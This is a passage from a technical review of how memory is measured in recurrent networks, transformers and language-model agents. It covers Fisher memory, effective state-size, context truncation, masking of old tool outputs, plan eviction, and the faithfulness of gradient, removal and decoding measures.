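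Larger networks are different. Ganguli and colleagues proved that the sum of $J_k$ over all lags is exactly 1 for any normal matrix $A$, meaning one whose eigenvectors are at right angles to each other. This includes all symmetric and orthogonal matrices, so a hundred units connected in this way preserve no more of a noisy signal in total than one unit does. For other matrices, the sum can be as high as $N$. A chain can come close to this limit if each unit multiplies what it passes on by a weight $g$ above 1, because the signal grows before most of the noise joins it. For a chain,

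$$J_k = \frac{g^{2k}}{1 + g^2 + \dots + g^{2k}}$$

up to the last unit, and 0 after that. For 100 units, this gives:

| Network | Memory capacity without noise | Total Fisher memory |
|---|---|---|
| Random orthogonal matrix, scaled by 0.99 | 100 | 1 |
| Chain, $g = 1$ | 100 | 5.2 |
| Chain, $g = 1.05$ | 100 | 12.1 |
| Chain, $g = 2$ | 100 | 75.3 |

The last value is unrealistic because an input would grow by a factor of about $6 \times 10^{29}$ by the end of that chain, and any real unit would saturate long before then. Ganguli and colleagues found that in networks with saturating units the total cannot exceed $\sqrt{N}$, which is 10 for a network of this size.

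Chains also have an advantage in trained networks. Orhan and Pitkow (2019), in *Improved memory in recurrent neural networks with sequential non-normal dynamics*, trained plain recurrent networks of 100 units to reproduce ten symbols at the end of a 500-step sequence. They counted a run as successful if its error fell below half that of a random baseline. None of the 594 runs that started from orthogonal weights succeeded, compared with 46 of the 462 that started from a chain. Dobson and Ragni's orthogonal networks had similar trouble with copying. Orhan and Pitkow also found that nonlinear units make old inputs harder to decode, even without noise. This effect was stronger in an orthogonal network, where inputs from different times mix in the same units, than in a chain, where they stay separate.

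### Nonlinear functions of the past

A network with low memory capacity may still retain information about its past inputs. It may have combined them in a way that a linear probe cannot undo, as did the agent that recorded only whether a count was odd or even.

Information processing capacity is defined in the same way as memory capacity, except that the target can be any polynomial function of past inputs, such as $x_{t-1}x_{t-2}$. The researcher adds up the capacities for a complete set of uncorrelated functions. As Takasu and Aoyagi explain, the total equals the number of units read out, provided that the units don't duplicate one another and the state depends only on the inputs, not on where the network started. More capacity for remembering single inputs therefore leaves less for nonlinear computation. In Takasu and Aoyagi's simulations, capacity for third-degree functions increased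 as the growth of linear capacity slowed, and capacity for higher degrees increased after that.

This total has the same weakness as Jaeger's, since it is fixed in advance for a large class of networks. The breakdown by lag and degree is more informative but takes far more work. Lags 0 to 50 and degrees up to three already give 24,803 functions, and distinguishing a small capacity from chance takes a long simulation. If the researcher knows which function of the past the task requires, it's easier to probe for that one.

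### Effective state-size

Memory capacity includes information that the network never uses. *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size* (Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a measure based on the network's outputs. Many layers in modern sequence models, including attention and state-space layers, compute their outputs as $y = Tu$, where $u$ is the sequence of inputs and $T$ is a matrix that may depend on those inputs. The effective state-size at a given step is the rank of the block of $T$ that connects earlier inputs to the present and future outputs. This rank is the size of the smallest recurrent state that could produce the same outputs if $T$ is fixed, and a lower limit on that size if $T$ depends on the input.

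For the chain of 101 units whose policy reads only the first unit, the block is all zeros, so the effective state-size is 0 even though the memory capacity is 101. The measure therefore shows that the stored inputs never reach the output. However, it applies to a layer's output, which later layers may not use.

An exact rank counts even negligible connections, so Parnichkun and colleagues approximate it in two ways from the block's singular values, which measure the strength of its independent connections. The first counts the singular values above a chosen tolerance. The second divides each singular value by their sum to get shares $p_m$, then computes $\exp(-\sum_m p_m \ln p_m)$. If the singular values are 1 and 0.1, the first gives 1 at a tolerance of 0.2 and 2 at 0.05, while the second gives 1.36.

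Researchers trained four kinds of attention-based model to recall which values went with which keys, and compared the effective state-size with the state size each architecture provides. Relative to the number of pairs to remember, the effective size correlated with accuracy much more strongly than the available size did. The comparison also distinguished two kinds of failure. Some models with small states used nearly all of the available size and needed more. Others had a large state but failed to use it during training, so enlarging the state would not be the obvious remedy. This second failure occurred with 128 pairs in two designs whose states fade over time.

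In language models, the effective state-size changes over the course of a text. In Falcon Mamba 7B, a model with a recurrent state, it dipped at tokens that separate pieces of text, as if the model were clearing its memory. Parnichkun and colleagues also trained four models with a billion parameters each. The dips were clearest in the model with ordinary attention, weaker in the one whose rate of forgetting depended on the input, weaker still in the one whose rate did not, and absent in the one that used linear attention without forgetting. The models' ability to recall earlier word pairs followed nearly the same order, although four models are too few to establish that the dips cause better recall. Averaging the effective state-size over a whole text would hide these dips.

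Effective state-size measures how much of the past a layer uses, but not how old that information is. For the leaky integrator it is 1 for every $a$, like the total memory capacity. To make it sensitive to lag, one could keep only the part of the block for inputs at least $k$ steps old, and define the memory horizon as the largest $k$ at which a singular value still exceeds the tolerance. For the leaky integrator, the only nonzero singular value of this part is $a^k/(1-a^2)$ when the block is long. At a tolerance of 0.1, the horizon would be 37 steps for $a = 0.9$ and 618 for $a = 0.99$.

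## How far back transformers and language-model agents use their context

A recurrent network may have lost an old observation by the time it matters, while a transformer still has it in its cache if the context window is long enough. Retrieval is uncertain, however, because a later query has to match the old key well enough for the old value to make a difference, and the remaining layers have to use that value. Once an observation has left the context, the model can recover it only from something that still contains it, such as the model's own later text, a file or a web page that it can reopen.

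### Why attention weights are weak evidence

Attention weights resemble an influence profile, since they are positive and add up to 1 in each layer. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, used them to study agents that answer difficult questions by searching for documents. They averaged the weights over layers at the first token of each reasoning step. The agents' own past reasoning received 53.7% of the attention and past tool outputs 25.6%, although tool outputs made up over 85% of the text. The latest output received about 10%, the one before it 1.7%, and older ones about 0.7%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agents had largely stopped attending to old outputs.

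Attention weights alone can't establish how far back a transformer uses its context. A layer adds up values multiplied by their weights, so a token with a weight of 0.9 and a value of length 0.01 contributes less than a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value of length 1. Information can also reach the output indirectly. Suppose token 1,000 shows that a test failed, and an early layer copies this information into the representation of token 5,000. If the last token then attends only to token 5,000, its weight on token 1,000 is zero, but the next action may depend entirely on the failed test.

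Measuring at the first token of a reasoning step may also miss some use of the context, because the model may look up a date or a file name only when it is about to write it. When Zhang and colleagues removed the old outputs, some agents did get worse.

### How far stacked windows reach

To save computation, some transformers let each layer attend only to the last $W$ tokens, but the whole network can reach further back. In the first layer, the representation at position $t$ draws on tokens $t-W+1$ to $t$. The second layer draws on first-layer representations at those same positions, and the oldest of these contains information from up to $W-1$ tokens earlier. After $L$ layers, the network can reach back at most $L(W-1)$ tokens, or about $LW$.

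Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, tested a transformer with 22 layers and an attention window of 256 tokens. It could in principle use information from more than 5,000 tokens back, but its predictions of text from books improved little with more than about 1,000 tokens of context.

MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* argues that the effective reach is of the order of $W$, whatever the number of layers. One reason is that each layer adds its result to its input, so most of what a position passes upwards is its own earlier content. A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that 95% of each new representation comes from the same position and 5% from attention. Information from more than $4(W-1)$ tokens back then has to pass through attention in at least five of the 22 layers.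 The share of the final representation that does so is

$$\sum_{j=5}^{22}\binom{22}{j}\,0.05^{\,j}\,0.95^{\,22-j} \approx 0.004.$$

With $W = 256$, at most 0.4% of the content comes from more than 1,020 tokens back. The 95% figure is an assumption, and even under it a deeper network would reach somewhat further, so "whatever the number of layers" is too strong for this example. A trained network can also carry selected information further by concentrating its attention on one important token in each window and passing that content along.

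### Cutting and altering the text

The usual measure for language models is the loss, the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens the model has to predict, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the actual token. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Researchers cut the context to the last $n$ tokens and record how much the loss rises.

*Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal, He and colleagues, 2018) defined the effective context size as the number of tokens that brings perplexity within 1–2% of its value with the full context. For LSTM language models, it was about 200 tokens. Shuffling the words more than 50 tokens back made no difference, but replacing them with other text did, so the networks seemed to retain the topic of distant text but not its word order.

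Sun and colleagues ran similar tests on a transformer that accepts 8,192 tokens. Its perplexity stopped improving beyond about 2,000 tokens of context, and shuffling or replacing up to 6,000 distant tokens hardly changed its overall perplexity, but some individual predictions depended strongly on distant text. In one book, the model predicted "Chapter V" because "Chapter IV" had appeared 2,300 tokens earlier. When the researchers changed the earlier title to "Chapter V", the loss on the later "V" rose by more than 10, meaning the model assigned it a probability at least 22,000 times lower.

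Such cases are easy to miss in an average. A 1% change in perplexity is a change of about 0.01 in the loss. If distant text lowers the loss by 10 on one token in a thousand and has no effect on the rest, the average improvement only just reaches that threshold. Theory also predicts small averages, by an argument that *Lost in the Middle* (2023) credits to Sharan and colleagues. Suppose the past of a text contains $I$ bits of information about its entire future. Text more than $n$ tokens old can then improve predictions by at most $I/n$ bits per token on average. With $I = 100$ and $n = 10{,}000$, that is 0.01 bits, even for a perfect model. A flat loss curve is therefore poor evidence that an agent will ignore an old instruction, because the instruction may affect only a few tokens in a long record.

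O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, point out the opposite danger, that unfamiliar input alone may make a model do worse, as in the tests on agents. They therefore measured usable information, or how much information a given kind of model can extract from a context. Most of it came from local word order and content words such as nouns, according to the summary in *Simple Local Attentions Remain Competitive for Long-Context Tasks* (2021).

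Maiorca and colleagues used gradients to measure the influence of earlier text and found that it declines slowly with distance. This suggests that newer language models use distant text more than one would expect from the early loss curves.

The method of removal also matters in a transformer. Deleting a token from the text and rerunning the model removes all its effects, but also shifts the positions of later tokens. Deleting only the token's cache entry preserves the positions, but leaves any copies of its information in later entries. In the failed-test example, the entry for token 5,000 would still contain the result. Blocking attention from the last token to token 1,000 leaves the same copies. Removing them without shifting positions requires blocking attention to the old token from every later position, in every layer, and recomputing the cache.

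In a retrieval test, a researcher places a fact at different depths in a long text and asks the model for it. Models often find facts near the beginning or end of the text more reliably than facts in between, a result named after the paper *Lost in the Middle*. These tests show whether a model can use an old fact when a question points to it, but an agent usually has to notice for itself that something it saw earlier has become relevant.

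According to the summary in *Ingest*, Andy Chung and colleagues tested how far back web agents use their context by inserting irrelevant tasks between two tasks that depended on each other. Success rates fell from 40–50% to under 10% as the context grew to 150,000 tokens. The models included Claude 3.7 and GPT-4.1, which are much weaker than those of late 2026, so the figures are weak evidence about current agents. Agents often failed by getting stuck repeating actions, which is not necessarily a failure of memory. *LOCA-bench* (2026), a newer benchmark, also tests agents with growing contexts.

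### Transformers trained by reinforcement learning

Transformer policies can learn to recall a single cue over a long delay, as Ni and colleagues showed in the Passive T-Maze. But their transformers had trouble with some tasks that need only a short memory, apparently because transformers need more data to learn.

Lu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs*, explain why recall isn't always enough. They use a result by Hahn about transformers with fixed weights. Changing one of $n$ inputs, other than the last, changes the final representation by at most a constant divided by $n$. This is because attention scores have an upper limit, so a single old token gets an ever smaller share as other tokens accumulate. If the right token has a score of 10 and all the others have a score of 0, its weight is

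$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + n - 1}.$$

This is 0.94 for 1,500 tokens, 0.18 for 100,000 and 0.02 for a million. The limit is therefore compatible with good recall at 1,500 steps.

A single input affects a transformer's representation less as the episode gets longer. This is a more serious problem for an agent that has to tell whether a count is odd or even, because changing any one input should reverse its action, however long the episode. Lu and colleagues assume that a small change in the representation can cause only a proportionally small change in the policy's output, so in a long enough episode, changing one input has too little effect to reverse the action. No transformer that meets this assumption can solve the task at every length, whereas a recurrent network needs only one bit of memory.

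A second result covers episodes of limited length. If a widely believed conjecture about computational complexity is true, there are tracking tasks for which a transformer of fixed depth would need a width that grows faster than any polynomial in the episode's length. A shell game with five cups and arbitrary swaps would be such a task, though one with three cups would not. The transformer could have every swap in its window and still fail to track the hidden cube, so a longer window would not help. Lu and colleagues knew of no existing benchmark this hard. In their experiments, the LRU, a recurrent design, did well on a range of tasks, including some where transformers struggled.

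Full access to the past can also be worse than a learned summary. Gupta, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Memo*, trained agents to find one object after another in simulated houses. After every 256 steps, the network produced 32 summary vectors. Later steps could attend to these vectors but not to the original observations. These agents had a 7.5% higher success rate than agents with the full history, with an eighth of the tokens in context. Agents that could not attend to earlier searches did much worse than either, so experience from those searches helped.

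The agents with summaries and those with the full history both improved for about 10,000 steps, 2.5 times the length of their training context, and then declined. They crossed the same rooms many times, so their later observations repeated much of what they had seen before. The long improvement therefore does not show that they used observations from 10,000 steps back.

### Masking old tool outputs

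A language-model agent works in turns. In each turn, the model writes some reasoning, calls a tool (for example, to run a test), and receives the output. The software around the model, called a scaffold, determines how much of the record of earlier turns the model receives in the next turn. Observation masking replaces tool outputs more than $M$ turns old with a short placeholder but keeps the model's reasoning and actions.

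Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, tried this with $M = 10$ on the 500 software repair tasks in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Runs could last up to 250 turns, and tool outputs made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn.

| Model | Solved with full record (%) | Solved with masking (%) | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0 | 15.0 | −51% |
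| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0 | 24.6 | −10% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4 | 54.8 | −53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8 | 35.6 | −56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4 | 36.4 | −57% |

Only the last model's solve rate changed by a statistically significant amount. The others did about as well without the exact text of outputs more than ten turns old. Their memory horizon may still have been much longer than ten turns, because they could read their own earlier reasoning, which may have repeated the important parts of those outputs. They could also reopen files.

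A window length, counted in turns, that works for one scaffold may not suit another. In a smaller test with the OpenHands scaffold, a ten-turn window made performance much worse, while a 58-turn window worked well. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that this is because OpenHands keeps attempts that failed because of syntax errors, while their first scaffold removes them. Ten turns in OpenHands would then contain less useful history.

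When Zhang and colleagues masked all but the last five outputs of their search agents, the change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 11.7 percentage points to a loss of 4.8. The gain was largest for a mid-sized model with a good search tool, which presumably found the right documents but had trouble picking them out from the others. The loss was largest for GPT-OSS-120B on the GAIA benchmark, where accuracy fell from 72.8% to 68.0%. The published percentages fit a set of 103 questions, so the model answered only five fewer questions correctly.

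On another benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus, the same model scored 79.4% with the full record and 79.5% with masking. The model did use the old outputs, even though the scores were nearly equal. Masking corrected about as many answers as it made wrong, and the model made 69 more tool calls per question with masking. Questions whose answers went from right to wrong took especially many extra calls, because the agents had to search again and re-open pages. Counting repeated work can therefore reveal a dependence on old outputs that doesn't show up in accuracy.

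Old tool outputs can also mislead an agent. *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) describes agents that enter expenses in business software. Early outputs show the form as it was before later changes, so an agent may mistake old values for current ones. Agents that kept only the last five tool calls did better than agents with the full history.

An agent can also train under the context limit it will later work with, so that it isn't tested on unfamiliar records. *LexiHorizon* (2026) trained a search agent this way, keeping its full reasoning and actions but only recent outputs. The agent made more tool calls than one trained without this limit, but its 95th-percentile context length was 76.6% lower. *ContextRender* (2026) selects old outputs partly by whether the agent has used them again, rather than by age alone. With 6,000 tokens of history, it did better than the other context-management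 methods in its comparison.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, report something closer to an ordinary truncation curve. Their agent ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash and did 40 tasks in programming, office work, security and web use, with sliding windows of three sizes:

| Window size | Average score | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56.4 | 2.95 million |
| 10 | 62.1 | 1.98 million |
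| 20 | 68.7 | 2.02 million |
| Full history | 67.5 | 1.89 million |

The agent used the most tokens with the shortest window, probably because it had to redo work it could no longer see. A window of 20 appears to be enough, but with 40 tasks, differences of a few points could be due to chance. The same agent with its full history scored 62.7 on a set of 80 tasks and 69.9 on all 260.

With a very small window, an agent without context management can also fail a task because its record no longer fits, rather than because it has forgotten something. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) therefore counts these failures separately.

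### Evicting a plan

Agents often write a plan at the start of a task, and a scaffold may later remove it to save space. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) tested this with Llama-3.1-70B in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as heating food and putting it away. The agent attempted each of 30 tasks five times under each condition.

| What the agent could read | Successes out of 150 |
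|---|---|
| Full history | 85 (56.7%) |
| System prompt and last four messages | 33 (22.0%) |
| The same, plus the plan | 31 (20.7%) |
| The same, plus occasional reminders of the plan | 37 (24.7%) |

The gap of 34.7 points between the first two rows cannot be attributed to losing the plan, because keeping the plan (third row) recovered none of the loss. Removing the older messages also removed earlier actions and observations, and a plan is of limited use to an agent that no longer knows which cupboards it has searched. Mehta and Datta reach the same conclusion. They no longer had the results for individual tasks, so they give no margins of error, but a gap of this size is unlikely to be chance.

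They also measured how strongly the plan affected the model's internal activity. In a method they call replay pairing, the model reads the same recorded actions and observations twice, once with the exchange that produced the plan and once without it. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are its internal activity just before it chooses an action, the contrast is

$$1 - \cos(h_A, h_B),$$

which is 0 if the two point in the same direction. Averaged over 15 layers, the contrast was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second.

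The drop doesn't show that the model forgot the plan after one action. From the second action on, both records include the reasoning the model wrote for the first action with the plan in view, so the record without the plan may still contain parts of it. The two records also differ in length, and a difference in internal activity need not affect the action. In another model, Qwen3-32B, the contrast grew over time, although that test was small and used longer runs. Mehta and Datta warn that a fading contrast does not make it safe to remove the plan.

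### When an agent can forget its reasoning

Wang, Luo and colleagues found that an agent's written reasoning mattered less when its conclusions were also stored elsewhere. They restarted an agent from fixed points with different parts of its record removed. When they kept only the latest reasoning, the agent scored 0.872, the same as with the full history. When they deleted only the latest reasoning, it scored 0.760, and when they deleted all the reasoning, it scored 0.675. But once the agent had saved the relevant code to disk, clearing the reasoning that followed left its score unchanged at 0.759. In another test, they hid an error message that the agent had already received, and the agent ran another command and got the same error.

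In ordinary runs, when a plan or conclusion existed only in an agent's reasoning, the agent later worked it out again, reasoned further or changed its plan in 67.3% of cases, compared with 36.2% when it was also in code, files or tool outputs. The two groups contained different tasks, and within the same task the difference was 19.8 percentage points.

Complete runs gave a seemingly contradictory result. Deleting all past reasoning before each new request raised the average score on 80 tasks from 62.7 to 71.8. Most of the gain came from the security tasks, where the score rose by 23 points. But deleting a random 5% of the reasoning tokens also raised the security score, by 20 points. Deleting so few tokens seems unlikely to rid the agent of a harmful memory, so the improvement probably has another cause.

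Interventions in live runs can also have unpredictable effects. Randomly removing 10% of the reasoning reduced the total input over the run by 60.5%, while removing 20% reduced it by only 44.0%. A small deletion can change the agent's next action and therefore the outputs it receives, so the agent may finish much sooner or later.

To isolate the effect of old reasoning on a single prediction, Wang, Luo and colleagues used a second model, Qwen3.5-9B. They ran it with and without the reasoning, then copied its internal activity at the last position from the first run into the second. If $P_{\text{full}}$, $P_{\text{del}}$ and $P_{\text{patch}}$ are the next-token probabilities with the reasoning, without it and after copying, the share of the effect that the copy restores is

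$$1 - \frac{D(P_{\text{full}}\,\|\,P_{\text{patch}})}{D(P_{\text{full}}\,\|\,P_{\text{del}})},$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Copying at layer 4 restored 5% of the effect, at layer 20 46% and at layer 28 72%. Most of the information from the old reasoning therefore reached the last position in the middle and later layers. (The 98% at layer 31 is less informative, because hardly any computation remains after that layer.) This was not the model that did the tasks, so the result does not show how the agent itself used its reasoning.

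### Testing the model together with its stores

An agent can keep information longer than its context window would otherwise allow if it writes the information down. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) gave four models five facts to remember over six turns, with a window too short to hold the whole conversation. Without help, every run ended with none of the five. Telling the models that their window was short made no difference. But when they were also told to repeat every fact in every reply, all 20 runs ended with all five.

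The window was equally short in each case, so a test of the model alone would find the same short memory horizon. The whole system, however, retained the facts for as long as it kept repeating them. Storing a fact in a file is more robust than repeating it, because the file remains available after turns in which the agent does not mention the fact.

*Planning with Transformers* (2026) bases its design on such a store. At each step the model receives only one block of an external memory. It then writes instructions into new blocks, chooses its actions and gives a pointer to the next instruction. A truncation test on the model's input would find almost no memory, even though an instruction could stay in a block for a long time before the model reads it.

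Summaries also store information from earlier turns, but whatever writes them determines what is kept. Lindenbauer and colleagues tested a scaffold in which a language model summarised 21 turns at a time and left the last ten unchanged. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode, the solve rate fell from 40.4% to 31.4%, a larger loss than with masking. With Qwen3-Coder, the solve rate barely changed, but runs were 15% longer. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries can hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead an agent to stop. If a different model writes the summaries, that model is also part of the agent's memory.

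Researchers therefore need to test the model together with everything it can read again. Suppose a user tells a coding agent in turn 3 not to edit a certain file, and the agent copies this into its notes. To find out whether the instruction still matters in turn 200, a researcher needs four versions of the run: with both the original message and the note, with only the message, with only the note, and with neither. Removing either one alone may have no effect, as with the sign shown twice in the T-maze. The researcher also has to check the agent's later reasoning and any summaries for further copies. Changing the note to name another file is a stronger test, because an agent that relies on the note should then avoid editing that file.

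A researcher can test whether an agent relies on earlier text in its context by making a small change to code the agent has written, such as renaming a function, and leaving the old name in the context. An agent that calls the function by its old name is relying on the earlier text, while one that uses the new name has read the file again. Removing the code instead would also destroy the agent's work.

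## When each measure can be trusted

Gradients, removal, decoding and memory capacity can give different results for the same agent, and which one to trust depends on the question. When an auditor wants to know whether old information affects what an agent does, a measure is faithful if its result matches what happens to the agent's behaviour when someone changes only that information in the history.

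More exactly, let $h$ be the real history, and let $C_k$ be a set of alternative histories that differ from it only in what happened at least $k$ steps ago. The agent's dependence on that part of the past is

$$F_k = \max_{c \in C_k} d\big(\pi(\cdot \mid h),\ \pi(\cdot \mid c)\big),$$

where $d$ is the total variation distance, as in $I_k$. A measure is faithful at tolerance $\delta$ if it reports a dependence when $F_k > \delta$ and none otherwise. The auditor chooses $C_k$ and $\delta$, and has to say what they are.

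This definition favors measures that remove or replace observations, since it tests measures by changing the past. This is partly deliberate, because an auditor usually wants to predict what the agent would have done after a different history. But if the worry is that an agent's saved state could leak a user's password, the standard should be whether someone can recover the password from that state. A decoder is then the right tool, even if the agent never acts on the password. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly argues that no standard is right for every purpose, but that researchers should report the one they chose.

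Removal tests can also be unfaithful under this definition, because $C_k$ may contain thousands of histories and a test covers only a few. In the maze that shows its sign twice, blanking one observation at a time changes nothing, so that test is unfaithful. In a linear network, gradients are faithful without any intervention because they predict the effect of every replacement exactly.

### Six small systems compared

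The table applies the four measures to examples from the previous sections. The copier here keeps its last 11 inputs in a chain and outputs the oldest. Each row is about an input from ten steps ago, except in the repeated-cue maze, where the signs appear nine and seven steps before the turn. Replacing an input means changing 1 to −1, or 0 to 1 for the counter. The total capacity values assume that inputs are independent and, for the latch, also small.

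| System | Gradient | Removal or replacement | Decoding score | Total capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 1 | Output changes by 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Latch | 0.00000002 | Turn reverses | 1 | 1 |
| Leaky integrator, $a = 0.9$ | 0.35 | Output changes by 0.70 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Unread chain | 0 | No effect | 1 | 101 |
| Odd–even counter | 1 or 0 | Turn reverses | 0 | 0 |
| Repeated cue | 1 for each sign | No effect if one sign is blank, a guess if both are | 1 for each sign | 1 |

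The strangest entry is the counter's gradient. If $s$ is 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even one, and $x$ is the new signal, a network could update the count by either of these rules:

$$s + x - 2sx \qquad \text{or} \qquad \tfrac12\big(1 - \cos \pi(s+x)\big).$$

Both rules give the right answer whenever $s$ and $x$ are 0 or 1, so the two networks always behave identically. But the gradient has size 1 at every lag under the first rule and is exactly 0 under the second. This is because the gradient depends on how the network would respond to signals such as 0.01, which never occur.

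The latch's gradient is wrong for a similar reason, since the effect of a tiny change to the cue fades while the effect of reversing it persists. The leaky integrator has the opposite problem, because its old input clearly affects the output but a probe can hardly recover it.

In the copier, a probe can also recover the ten newer inputs, although none of them affects the present output. The copier will use each of them later, but the unread chain never uses its old inputs. To distinguish the two cases, one has to change an input and let the episode continue.

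Decoding is also misleading about the repeated cue. The two signs always agree, so a network that kept only the second would still score 1 for both. The gradient detects both signs, but only when measured on their sum. The gradient of the turn itself is zero because the turn depends on whether the sum is positive.

Total capacity is the least informative column. It is highest for the chain that is never read and zero for the counter, even though every input to the counter matters.

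$D_m$, the comparison of runs that start from two real states, gives the correct result in all six systems. With $m = 10$ (or 7 in the maze), it detects the old information in the five systems that use it and detects nothing in the unread chain.

### Conditions for each measure

Gradients are reliable when the output is a smooth, almost linear function of the old observation. If the second derivative never exceeds $M$ in absolute value between the original value $x$ and its replacement $x'$, the change predicted from the gradient is off by at most $M(x'-x)^2/2$. With a gradient of 0.35, $M = 0.05$ and a change from 1 to −1, the predicted change is 0.70 in size and the error is at most 0.1. Nobody knows $M$ for a large network, so the practical check is to replace a few observations and compare the actual changes with the predicted ones.

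Removal can be trusted when the agent could have encountered the altered history and the researcher has also removed other copies of the same information. Redundancy can also exist inside the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes cases where researchers disabled part of a network and its behaviour did not change because other parts compensated. Seeing no change after disabling one memory unit is therefore weak evidence that the agent doesn't use the information stored there, just as it would be after blanking one of two signs that give the same information.

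Decoding shows what the state contains if the score beats the controls described earlier. Comparing the trained network with 20 untrained ones, each with different random weights, is enough for a basic test. If the trained network beats all 20, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. To show that the agent uses the content, the researcher still has to change it and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

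Memory capacity limits how well a linear probe can recover past inputs across all lags. If the total capacity is 12, the probe can score 0.9 or more at no more than 13 lags, because 14 such scores would add up to at least 12.6. This limit doesn't cover nonlinear uses of the past, and it holds only for the inputs used to measure it. Ballarin and colleagues showed that rescaling the input can move the same network's capacity from its maximum down to 1, so a published capacity is nearly meaningless without the input scale.

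### General results on attribution

Researchers who study image classifiers ran into these problems earlier with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to a decision. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested several ways of making these maps. The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. The second trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. A map that reflects what a network learned should change in both tests.

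Maps made from plain gradients changed when the weights were randomised. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that sets some negative gradients to zero, produced almost the same maps with random weights. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which needs no training. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one. Its maps still looked similar after randomisation when the signs of the scores were ignored, but with the signs included, the correlation with the original maps fell to zero almost at once.

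Influence profiles use norms, so they also ignore signs and need the same check. *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range* cites Adebayo and colleagues as a caution, but its tables include no untrained networks.

Researchers disagree about how much the check proves. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review, treats passing it as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights, and cites work in which the choice of task caused failures. Networks with random weights do carry old inputs forward, so a memory profile that stays the same after randomization is a reason to investigate further but doesn't prove that the measure is wrong.

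*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for flexible models such as neural networks, Integrated Gradients and SHAP (a method based on Shapley values) cannot guarantee better than random guessing about how the output responds when an input changes. The proof covers any method whose scores are complete and linear. Complete scores add up to the difference between the output and its value at a baseline. Linear scores treat inputs separately when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, so each input gets the score it would get alone.

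For example, suppose an agent's output depends on a temperature reading from ten steps ago. The output is 0 at the baseline of 0 degrees and 1 at the actual reading of 20 degrees, so completeness gives the reading a score of 1. The score is the same whether the output rises by 0.05 per degree, jumps to 1 at 10 degrees and stays there, or climbs to 2 at 10 degrees and then falls by 0.1 per degree. If these patterns continue past 20 degrees, a reading five degrees higher would raise the output by 0.25, leave it unchanged or lower it by 0.5, respectively.

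The plain gradient at 20 degrees gets all three right, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it is reliable for small enough changes. In their experiments on eight datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

The theorem assumes a baseline outside the range of changes in question, so it does not apply if an auditor uses the alternative history as the baseline. If the two histories differ in one observation, the scores for that observation add up to exactly the change in the output. But in that case, running the network on both histories and subtracting the outputs is simpler.

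Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend defining the question and then running the model many times on altered inputs. They consider a model whose output changes no faster than its input, and ask whether changing the input by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five runs give a 92% chance of detecting this when the input is one number. For ten numbers together, they estimate that a 90% chance requires roughly 20,000 runs. Repeated runs therefore work best when the auditor already suspects a particular observation.

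Later papers sometimes misstate the theorem. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) write that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP has both. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the theorem as ruling out any method that meets a small set of reasonable demands. This is also too broad, because the theorem does not cover plain gradients, which are not complete. The survey's more useful main point is that each method builds in choices users rarely see, such as the baseline, and that these choices cause much of the disagreement between methods.

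Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, respond that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They prove that if the model is nearly linear, all methods satisfying completeness, linearity and a third axiom (an input that never affects the output scores zero) give nearly the same scores, close to the gradient multiplied by the distance from the baseline. They keep only linearity and build scores from simpler pieces. One version scores an input by averaging the output over all values of the other inputs. That version would fail on the odd–even counter, because the average is 0.5 whether the signal being scored was 0 or 1.

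Caraker and colleagues' own theorem is about inputs that carry the same information, like the two signs in the maze. Suppose one of two equally good models relies more on the first sign and the other relies more on the second. A faithful ranking has to match each model, a stable one has to be the same for both, and a complete one cannot contain ties, so no ranking can be all three. Caraker and colleagues found such instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. They suggest averaging over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. That average is unsuitable for auditing one particular agent, because the auditor needs to know which sign that agent follows.

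### Memory used once in a thousand decisions

Suppose that 999 of an agent's decisions in 1,000 look back 3 steps and one looks back 5,000. The mean is

$$\frac{999 \times 3 + 5{,}000}{1{,}000} \approx 8,$$

although no decision looks back 8 steps. The median is 3, and so are the 99th and even the 99.9th percentiles. Only the maximum reveals the long memory.

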